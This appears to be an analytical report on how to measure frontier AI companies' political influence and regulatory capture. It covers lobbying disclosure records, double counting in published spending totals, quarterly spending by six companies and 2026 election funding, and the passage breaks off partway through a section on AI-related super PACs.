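# Measuring the political influence of frontier AI companies over time

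## What counts as political influence, and what counts as regulatory capture?

Frontier AI companies take part in politics as other large industries do. They hire lobbyists, spend money on elections, recruit former officials, fund research, send staff to technical committees and publish proposals for new laws. Political influence is a change in a government decision that would not have happened without a company's action. Regulatory capture is a narrower term for a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. No one can observe either directly. Lobbying reports show spending and registers list meetings, but it takes further evidence to show that a company changed a law, and more still to show that the change was against the public interest.

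### Which companies

The frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia should be counted with them because they invest in the developers and sell them computing power or chips.

Any total depends heavily on which organisations are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so nearly all their political spending concerns it. Google and Meta were lobbying on advertising, privacy and competition law long before chatbots, so their totals mix those subjects with AI. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia raises the sum further, but part of the increase is spending on cloud contracts or chip exports. If everyone who lobbies on AI were counted, the five developers would be a small part of the total. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and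 colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry organisations, a category far broader than AI developers, had hired 85% of those lobbyists.

Trade associations make the distinction even harder to draw, because a company's money can reach a legislator under the association's name. Two European experts told Wei and colleagues that larger corporations may have more control over these associations' decisions.

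### From spending to outcome

The path from a company's money to a government's decision has four stages: spending, access, influence and outcome. Spending pays for lobbyists, events, advertising and research. Some of it brings access, which is contact with decision-makers through a meeting, a hearing or a seat on a committee. Access sometimes produces influence, which shows in the outcome if other groups' influence doesn't outweigh it. The outcome is the law, rule or enforcement decision the government makes, or the lack of one. Leverage is separate from these stages. It is the capacity to influence decisions, whether or not a company uses it. A government that relies on a company's models may give way to the company before anyone asks for a meeting.

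Any link can break, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. Seventeen days later the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts these events and reports that, eleven weeks after the essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already described the warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

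Counting access would put that September near the top of any industry's record, while counting statutes would give a score of zero. The zero is questionable because the voluntary accord is also a policy outcome, and perhaps one that some signatories preferred to a statute. Settling that requires knowing what each company asked for. Even then, preference attainment (how close a policy outcome comes to what a company asked for) does not show whether the company caused the match.

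### A two-part test for capture

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, regulatory capture occurs when a policy outcome both goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

Regulatory capture requires both that industry influenced a policy and that the policy harms the public. Much of what people call capture meets only one of these conditions. If companies persuade a legislature to pass a law that benefits the public, they have had influence, but this is not capture. If officials write a bad law without any help from industry, that is a policy failure, even if companies profit from it. A company that lobbies hard for a harmful rule and loses has not achieved capture either.

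Wei and colleagues sort the harmful outcomes into problems with the content of policy (rules that are too weak, or that keep new firms out), its enforcement (an agency that makes exceptions for particular companies) and the structure of government around it (an agency without the money to act, or a poor federal law that overrides better state ones). Tracking only bills would miss the last two. One of their interviewees recalled Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that technology companies had sometimes broken long-standing rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. That would meet the second condition for capture only if the industry had helped create the enforcers' ignorance.

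The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The list included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment, which can conflict. Two people who agree on every fact about a law may still disagree on whether it is a case of capture because they rank these goals differently.

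### Strict rules or weak ones

The classic model comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its ...". In this account, established firms want strict rules because they keep rivals out. If complying with a licensing law costs every firm $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. Politicians agree to such rules because the few firms that gain from them organise to get them, while the costs are spread so thinly that the public hardly notices. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He recommends relying on general law, such as liability for harm, and writing few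 new statutes.

Later scholars, chiefly the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School, widened the idea of capture to include industries that seek weak rules or none. Moss and Carpenter write that there is no longer compelling evidence for the old view, in which powerful incumbents inevitably buy regulators to build barriers to entry, though it still appeals to many people in universities and in policy.

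Wei and colleagues point out that most commentators on AI governance mean Stigler's model when they say "regulatory capture". Yet most of the experts interviewed for the study worried about the opposite, that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Their examples included attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act and to raise the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as advanced.

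Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation to hold off competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter because a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is already a barrier. The other said that companies were not seeking such protection because they had yet to turn their products into a business. Both spoke in early 2024. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reported two profitable quarters in a row, so the second reason is now much weaker.

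When people use the two models together, both a company's support for regulation and its opposition to it count as signs of capture. An observer then can't tell from the company's position whether capture has occurred, and needs other evidence.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation that "consistently or repeatedly" serves the companies it governs at the public's expense, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). They require anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest was, show that policy shifted away from it, and provide evidence that the industry both intended and caused the shift. They observe that most claims of capture come without any serious attempt to show that the industry caused the shift.

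In a ProMarket article, Carpenter proposes that statutes passed by Congress, signed by the president and upheld by the courts can serve as a practical substitute for the public interest. Capture then means that special interests have shifted policy away from the statute's intent. Capture also ranges from weak to strong, so a finding of capture should include an estimate of how strong it is.

This approach works well for a drug regulator with decades of legislation behind it, but badly for frontier AI in the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law. Some states have, but Amodei writes in a June 2026 essay that Anthropic helped to pass California's SB 53 and supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. A researcher could fairly use those statutes to judge companies that later try to weaken them, but they are a poor standard for judging Anthropic, since it helped to get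 them passed.

Causation is even harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that several generations of research have mostly produced correlations. A government's decisions may match what an industry wants because the industry changed them or because officials already agreed. Causation may also run in reverse, with the threat of regulation prompting companies to spend on lobbying, so that the heaviest lobbying occurs around the strictest proposals. Evidence of intent is usually in internal documents, which outsiders seldom see.

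### One plan, two accusations

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors), and a managed pace for the most advanced models. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, the plan would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and would let the government block training or release.

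David Sacks, a venture investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture". Making the same argument as Stigler, he wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He had made a related complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system, and Sacks expected that threshold to eventually cover startups.

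The point about thresholds does not depend on who makes it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that any fixed threshold covers more firms as computing gets cheaper, and favors regulating the company rather than the model. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks prefers to let product liability discipline the industry.

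Other critics of Anthropic have the opposite concern. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, and he wants regulation, but he objects to the industry policing itself, with the company now winning the race setting the pace. On this view, the danger is rules that suit the companies because they are too lenient. This criticism applies more strongly to companies and trade associations that lobby against any regulation. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally oppose any rules for general-purpose AI, and the researchers add that many companies that favour regulation in public favour it much less in private.

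Amodei's plan does not currently meet the two-part test for capture because Congress has enacted none of it, so there is no outcome to judge. If Congress did enact it, the first condition would depend on which companies the law covered, what compliance cost them, and how much risk the law removed. Sacks's concern for small developers matters here, but so does safety advocates' longstanding reply that small models anyone can download and modify pose their own dangers.

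Some features of the plan fit the incumbent-protection story poorly. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes, Amodei says that federal law should be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Those terms would cost Anthropic something. (Ball's scheme, for comparison, would give developers who accept private oversight protection from lawsuits over what their customers do.)

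Other features fit regulatory capture well. Anthropic has begun to follow the framework voluntarily, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, which would spare them new costs while competitors have to catch up. A company that sincerely believed in its own safeguards would behave the same way, and the public evidence is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

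The same test applies to lobbying against regulation, except that here there is an outcome, because the absence of a federal law is itself a policy. Wei and colleagues list weak or missing rules among the forms capture can take. Whether the absence harms the public depends on what the missing law would have done, and it is just as unclear whether industry caused it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, attributes the stalled legislation to Republicans following President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, after midterm elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. If a law follows, the election will be an obvious alternative explanation to Anthropic's essays.

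Opponents of regulation also have an advantage in any simple tally of policy wins, because they get what they want when nothing passes, whether or not they helped cause that outcome.

### Two maps of the channels

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They showed interviewees a table of 15 mechanisms by which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions policymakers talk about, came up in 15 interviews. Examples include the claim that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, and companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which can become the template for law. Advocacy, meaning direct contact such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture came up in 10. In academic capture, companies fund laboratories, support sympathetic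 professors or supply computing power that university researchers lack, and the academics in turn influence policymakers.

Most of these experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy at that point, though many disliked how much influence it had. The sample was limited because the researchers found people through searches, lists and referrals, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The counts record the number of interviews in which someone named a channel as important, not how strongly the channel works. The table may also have prompted some answers. No rules for general-purpose AI were in force yet in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the interviewees had little enforcement to judge.

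In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were narrative capture, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

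Each of the 249 instances is a passage in a news article that fits a pattern. The count does not show whether a government decision changed or whether the public was worse off as a result. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, may do harm without influencing any policymaker. News articles also over-represent public statements, and three of the four events were summits, where such statements are a large part of what happens, so narratives were likely to score high. Still, both studies ranked framing and argument highest, one using insiders' accounts and the other using press coverage. That agreement is some reason to take this channel seriously, though neither study measured its effect.

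### Which channels leave public data

The channels that experts name most often are mostly not the ones with the best records.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Speeches, consultation responses and press coverage; no register |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying reports and some meeting registers; nothing for private dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding statements in papers and some grant disclosures |
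| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 | Very little, until a leak or a lawsuit |
| Status (deference to technical or social standing) | 7 | None |
| Media capture | 7 | Little beyond announced partnerships |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Election filings, except where a dark money group hides its donors |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Court dockets, and committee minutes where a committee publishes them |

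Researchers can also track job moves between government and industry (the revolving door) through employment histories and official biographies. Membership lists show who sits on some standards committees, but seldom who wrote which clause of a standard.

Money, meetings and jobs therefore dominate the measurable record, and all of them belong to the spending and access end of the chain. In 2023, for instance, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to a figure cited by one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. This is a good measure of access. Because such records are dated, researchers can compare them with later decisions, and they might also serve as early-warning indicators. The nearest equivalent for agenda-setting is to compare a company's published proposal with the wording of the eventual law.

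## What do lobbying records show, and what do they miss?

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms that try to influence the US federal government must report each quarter what they spent or earned, which subjects they raised and who did the lobbying. These reports are the most regular public record of AI companies' political spending. They are easy to add up incorrectly, and published totals for the same company can differ by millions of dollars.

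### Who must report, and what

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends.

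The 20% rule leaves out some of the people with the best access. A chief executive who meets the president twice in a quarter doesn't count as a lobbyist. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) named five lobbyists but not its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who sits on a White House advisory council on AI.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter is typical of what a company discloses. It gives one spending total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It then lists seven general issue codes, including defence, energy, health care and labour. For each code, it lists the bills or topics, the chambers and departments Anthropic contacted, and the lobbyists' names, with any former government posts. The form has no space for the date of a meeting or the name of the official.

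The lobbying disclosure form has no field for a company's position on a bill. Anthropic and Nvidia both list the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, two bills on chip exports. The companies have publicly taken opposite sides on export controls, but their reports on these bills look much the same.

Companies can also choose how to define their lobbying costs. Anthropic uses method A, the Act's own definition, which covers federal lobbying only. Nvidia uses method C, which borrows the tax code's definition of lobbying costs that a business cannot deduct. That definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, but covers executive-branch contacts only with the most senior officials. Nvidia's $1.29 million and Anthropic's $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026 therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

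Method A exempts a good deal of political work, including public relations, most campaigns that urge voters to contact Congress, testimony to a committee, public comments on proposed rules, and strategic advice from someone who never contacts an official to support that advice. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the defence company TurbineOne works with a large lobbying firm, Forbes Tate Partners, on its AI messaging. Because the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, nobody has to disclose the fees.

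### Six companies, quarter by quarter

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Dashes mark gaps in the series.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 0.26 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Q1 2024 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.16 | — | — | — |
| Q2 2024 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.16 | — | — | — |
| Q3 2024 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.16 | — | — | — |
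| Q4 2024 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 | — | — | — |
| Q1 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 8.0 | — | — |
| Q2 2025 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 5.8 | — | — |
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.90 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.51 | 6.7 | — | — |
| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Q3 2026 | — | — | — | 5.9 | — | — |

Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist, a site that republishes the filings. OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous compilation that matches press reports wherever the two overlap. The main sources for later quarters and the larger companies are two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in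 Washington* (2026), which relays figures from CNBC. Meta's figure for the latest quarter comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

A few quarterly entries were calculated by subtracting the other quarters from the total for a longer period. Nvidia's figure for the first quarter of 2025, $940,000, comes from a nine-month total of $3.46 million in Legis1, a lobbying database. Meta's second-quarter figure for 2025 comes from a half-year total of $13.8 million in Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (2025), and its fourth-quarter figure comes from an annual total of $26.29 million in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

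Almost all the growth in lobbying spending has come from the companies that sell little besides AI. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose nearly twentyfold between early 2024 and mid-2026, and OpenAI's more than tripled. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier years, according to a Financial Times report cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent less than a year earlier.

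The two AI developers still spend modestly on lobbying, though. Together they spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, about half of Meta's total and less than the $4.18 million that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin spent.

Some of Anthropic's increase in lobbying spending may be a response to political events rather than a cause of them. Its spending nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Axios noted that Anthropic's report for that quarter lists "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy", both central to the dispute. Spending reached another record the next quarter, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

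### How the same dollar gets counted twice

When a company has its own registered lobbyists and also hires an outside firm, the firm reports its fee as income, and the company reports its total lobbying expenses, which should already include that fee. Akin Gump, for instance, files as a lobbying firm with OpenAI as its client, while OpenAI files for itself. Adding up every report that mentions OpenAI therefore counts Akin Gump's fees twice.

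Legis1 puts Anthropic's cumulative lobbying spending up to September 2025 at $4.94 million, while Anthropic's own reports for the period come to $3.01 million. Legis1's total appears to be higher because it adds fees for outside firms and includes both versions of one report. Legis1 lists $1.02 million for three outside firms. The remaining $910,000 is exactly the amount on Anthropic's original report for the second quarter of 2025, which the company later replaced with a corrected one for $920,000.

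A better estimate is $3.22 million, about a third less than the published figure. It adds to the $3.01 million only the $210,000 that Anthropic spent in 2023, before it filed its own reports. The 2023 amount is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, whose totals for later periods seem to include the same addition as the published figure. It gives $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, while Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000.

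The same error probably explains a larger discrepancy in 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 22% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. CNBC's figures for the three companies in that quarter are $1.2 million, $1.97 million and $1.25 million, which add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less than POGO's figure implies.

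POGO also reports that spending rose by nearly 60% over the year, which implies roughly $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025. The companies' own reports for that quarter come to $3.83 million, leaving a gap of about $0.9 million. Outside fees would fill it:

- Anthropic's were about $170,000, the difference between the Washington Examiner's figure and the company's own.
- OpenAI's were between $210,000 and $320,000, going by the retainers that Ithildin lists.
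- Nvidia's were perhaps $460,000. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared a CBS News total of $10.5 million with the $4.97 million that Nvidia reported for 2025, and could not trace $3.7 million of the difference. The traceable $1.8 million is presumably a year of outside fees.

These add up to between $840,000 and $950,000. The match is close enough to make double counting the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from totals, and it is weaker for the second quarter of 2026. Double counting would explain that quarter's gap only if outside fees had nearly doubled in nine months. Anthropic registered another firm early in the year, but that alone would not account for such an increase.

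If POGO added the fees in every quarter, its growth rate could still be about right even though its dollar totals are too high. If spending grew 22% from CNBC's figure of $4.42 million, the three companies' own reports for the third quarter would total about $5.4 million.

To avoid double counting, a researcher should use the company's own report wherever one exists, and count outside firms' fees only for quarters when the company did not file. An amended report replaces the original. Trade associations can also cause double counting, because a company's total should include the share of its membership dues that an association spends on lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds the spending of 11 companies to that of their leading associations to reach $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, so it may count some dues twice.

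A change in who files can also look like a change in spending. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold, from $640,000 in 2024 to almost $5 million in 2025. The 2024 figure matches the fees of two outside firms at $80,000 each per quarter, the arrangement that Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* describes for early 2024. In 2025 Nvidia filed its own reports, which also cover lobbying by its own staff, so some of the increase may be work that previously went unreported.

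Corporate structure causes smaller differences. Munis (2026) explains in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that Alphabet reports through Google, YouTube and other subsidiaries. Issue One puts Alphabet's lobbying spending at $5.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, while CNBC puts Google's at $3.57 million. Researchers can use either figure in a time series, as long as they don't switch between them.

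### How much of it is about AI?

A lobbying report gives one amount for all the subjects it covers, so nobody outside a company like Meta can tell how much of its lobbying spending went to AI.

Bloomberg Government estimated that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Its reporters searched the firms' disclosures for a long list of keywords, including "artificial intelligence", "big data", "GPU" and "smart glasses", and counted the full amount on every report that matched. If a client paid a firm $60,000 to lobby mostly on tax and the report mentioned AI once, the total included all $60,000. Bloomberg Government acknowledges that some of this money may not relate to AI.

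That method overstates how much outside firms earned from AI lobbying. But it leaves out the reports companies file for themselves, which cover most of the largest companies' lobbying spending. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The $130 million also includes spending by AI companies' opponents, so it does not measure the companies' own lobbying. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI training, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

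Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* instead divides each report's amount equally among the issues it lists. For Anthropic's $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, this method would assign about $281,000 to each of the seven issue codes. Health care, with one line of description and three lobbyists, would get as much as defence, where all seven lobbyists worked on a long list of bills. Counting the full amount under every code would assign $1.97 million to each, and adding the codes together would then give $13.8 million. Neither method recovers the real split, so a study that assigns money to issues should publish both results as a range.

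### Counting lobbyists

Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing up dollars. According to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six. The total rose to 324 in the second quarter. Alphabet's count rose from 88 to 111, which more than accounts for the increase.

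A headcount gives the same weight to a full-time lobbyist as to a partner at an outside firm who barely crosses the 20% threshold. Outside firms can name several people on one contract, so the count can rise much faster than spending. OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to a newsletter archived by Political Emails. Its quarterly spending only doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024.

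Names also repeat within a single report, because the form lists lobbyists again under each issue code. Anthropic's seven lobbyists appear 34 times in its report for the second quarter of 2026. Any automated count of lobbyists has to match individuals across issue codes, firms and companies, even when their names are written differently.

### Lobbying relative to revenue

Lobbying intensity, which is lobbying spending divided by revenue over the same period, makes it possible to compare companies of very different sizes. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a private-company research firm. Its lobbying cost $1.02 million, so:

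1.02 million ÷ 5,700 million = 0.018%

Nvidia, founded in 1993, spent about $940,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025. Its revenue in the financial quarter that ended that April was $44.06 billion:

0.94 million ÷ 44,060 million = 0.002%

OpenAI and Nvidia spent almost the same amount on lobbying, but OpenAI's lobbying intensity was more than eight times Nvidia's. A congressional office would have noticed little difference between the two companies' lobbying. Intensity is a much better measure of how large a share of a company's budget goes to lobbying than of how much lobbying reaches the government.

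Fast revenue growth also distorts comparisons over time. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's lobbying spending and revenue both rose by 18%, to a record $1.2 million and to $6.7 billion respectively. Its lobbying intensity (spending as a share of revenue) therefore stayed at 0.018%. If both kept growing at that rate, OpenAI's lobbying spending would nearly double every year without changing its intensity. If spending doubled while revenue tripled, intensity would fall by a third.

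By contrast, the ratio of lobbying spending to sales is very high in a company's early years, when it has lobbyists but hardly any sales. The ratio is therefore a poor warning sign for an industry growing this quickly. Dollar amounts should come first, with the ratio included for comparison with slower-growing industries.

### State capitals and Brussels

Federal reports under method A do not cover lobbying in the states, where much of the US legislation on frontier AI has passed. Munis reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026, a contest that the companies' federal reports would not show. OpenAI supported a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic supported a bill that would have required developers to publish safety plans and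 report incidents.

Each state keeps its own lobbying register, with its own definition of lobbying, thresholds and deadlines, so state totals can't simply be added together. Some registers are more informative than the federal one. Colorado, for example, requires professional lobbyists to disclose whether they support, oppose or are monitoring a bill.

Companies could compile these figures themselves. In a resolution published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, shareholders urge Nvidia to expand its lobbying disclosure. They point out that Amazon already gives shareholders full reports on its state lobbying, and that Intel and Qualcomm report the trade association payments that go towards lobbying.

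The European Union's Transparency Register covers more kinds of activity than the US system. Organisations count the cost of position papers, commissioned research, events and public campaigns, as well as direct contact with officials. They declare the total as one annual estimate, usually a range, for their last completed financial year. That makes the register too slow and coarse to detect a sudden increase in spending during negotiations over a law. Registration is formally voluntary, but commissioners and their senior staff are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists.

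Because the definitions differ, the spending a company reports on the EU register and in the US covers different activities, and adding the two totals would give a number with no clear meaning. Double counting is a risk in the EU figures too, since a consultancy and its client both declare the same fee.

The EU discloses more about meetings than the US does. The Commission publishes the date, subject and organisation for meetings with its commissioners and senior officials. A US report shows only that a company contacted "the Senate" or "the Commerce Department" at some point during a three-month period.

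## How much election money comes from AI companies, and what has it achieved?

Frontier AI companies put little money into candidates' races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Far more came from people who lead or invest in them, above all OpenAI's president and the founders of a venture capital firm. The total ranges from under $2 million to almost $400 million, depending on whose donations are counted. The groups that received the money won most of the primaries they entered, but in close November races they spent most of their money on the losing side.

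### What each vehicle must disclose

US law bars companies from giving money directly to federal candidates. One alternative is a company PAC, which collects voluntary contributions from employees and passes them on to candidates. Anthropic registered one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Federal law caps each employee's contribution at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). At that limit, a thousand employees would raise only $5 million a year.

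A super PAC can take unlimited sums from companies or individuals and spend them on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. A dark money group, usually a nonprofit registered for "social welfare", can also take unlimited sums, without naming its donors. Inaugural committees pay for the festivities when a president takes office. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that Donald Trump dropped the custom of limiting donations to these committees after the 2024 election, and that the AI industry was among the donors who gave millions.

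| Vehicle | Donors | Spending | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company PAC | Public above $200 a year | Public | Monthly or quarterly in election years |
| Super PAC | Public above $200 a year | Public | Donors monthly or quarterly; larger ad purchases within 48 hours, or 24 hours near an election |
| Dark money group | Not public | Public for ads that openly back or oppose a candidate; mostly not for issue ads | Annual tax return |
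| Inaugural committee | Public from $200 | Not public | Within 90 days of the inauguration |

The exception for issue ads is wide. As NOTUS explains, a nonprofit can praise or attack a named candidate's record on AI as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

Super PACs report their ads much faster than their donors. Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports data centres, declared no donations up to 30 September 2026, but by mid-October it had spent $400,000 on a Senate race. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the money must have arrived after the reporting period closed. The Brennan Center warns that when a super PAC gets its money from another group, the original donors may not become public until after the race. If that other group is a dark money group, the super PAC's report gives only the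 group's name.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

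OpenAI is not among those donors, but press reports often treat Brockman's donations as the company's. When three of the group's candidates won primaries in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said that "OpenAI money has entered the chat". There is a case for that shorthand. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped to found the group, and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, evidently because they thought his giving reflected on the company. Still, a president's private gift is weaker evidence of what a company wants than a payment from the company itself.

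The total for Leading the Future is also uncertain. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, puts it at $125 million, citing Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Other evidence suggests about $76 million. The tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on the technology industry, showed $75.8 million in July, and the group reported no new donations in the following quarter. The known large gifts total $75 million, with $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans together. The $125 million probably includes pledges. Axios reported in March that the group planned to spend that amount, which may have included the $25 million that Brockman withdrew.

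### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

The rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation, the dark money group Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans).

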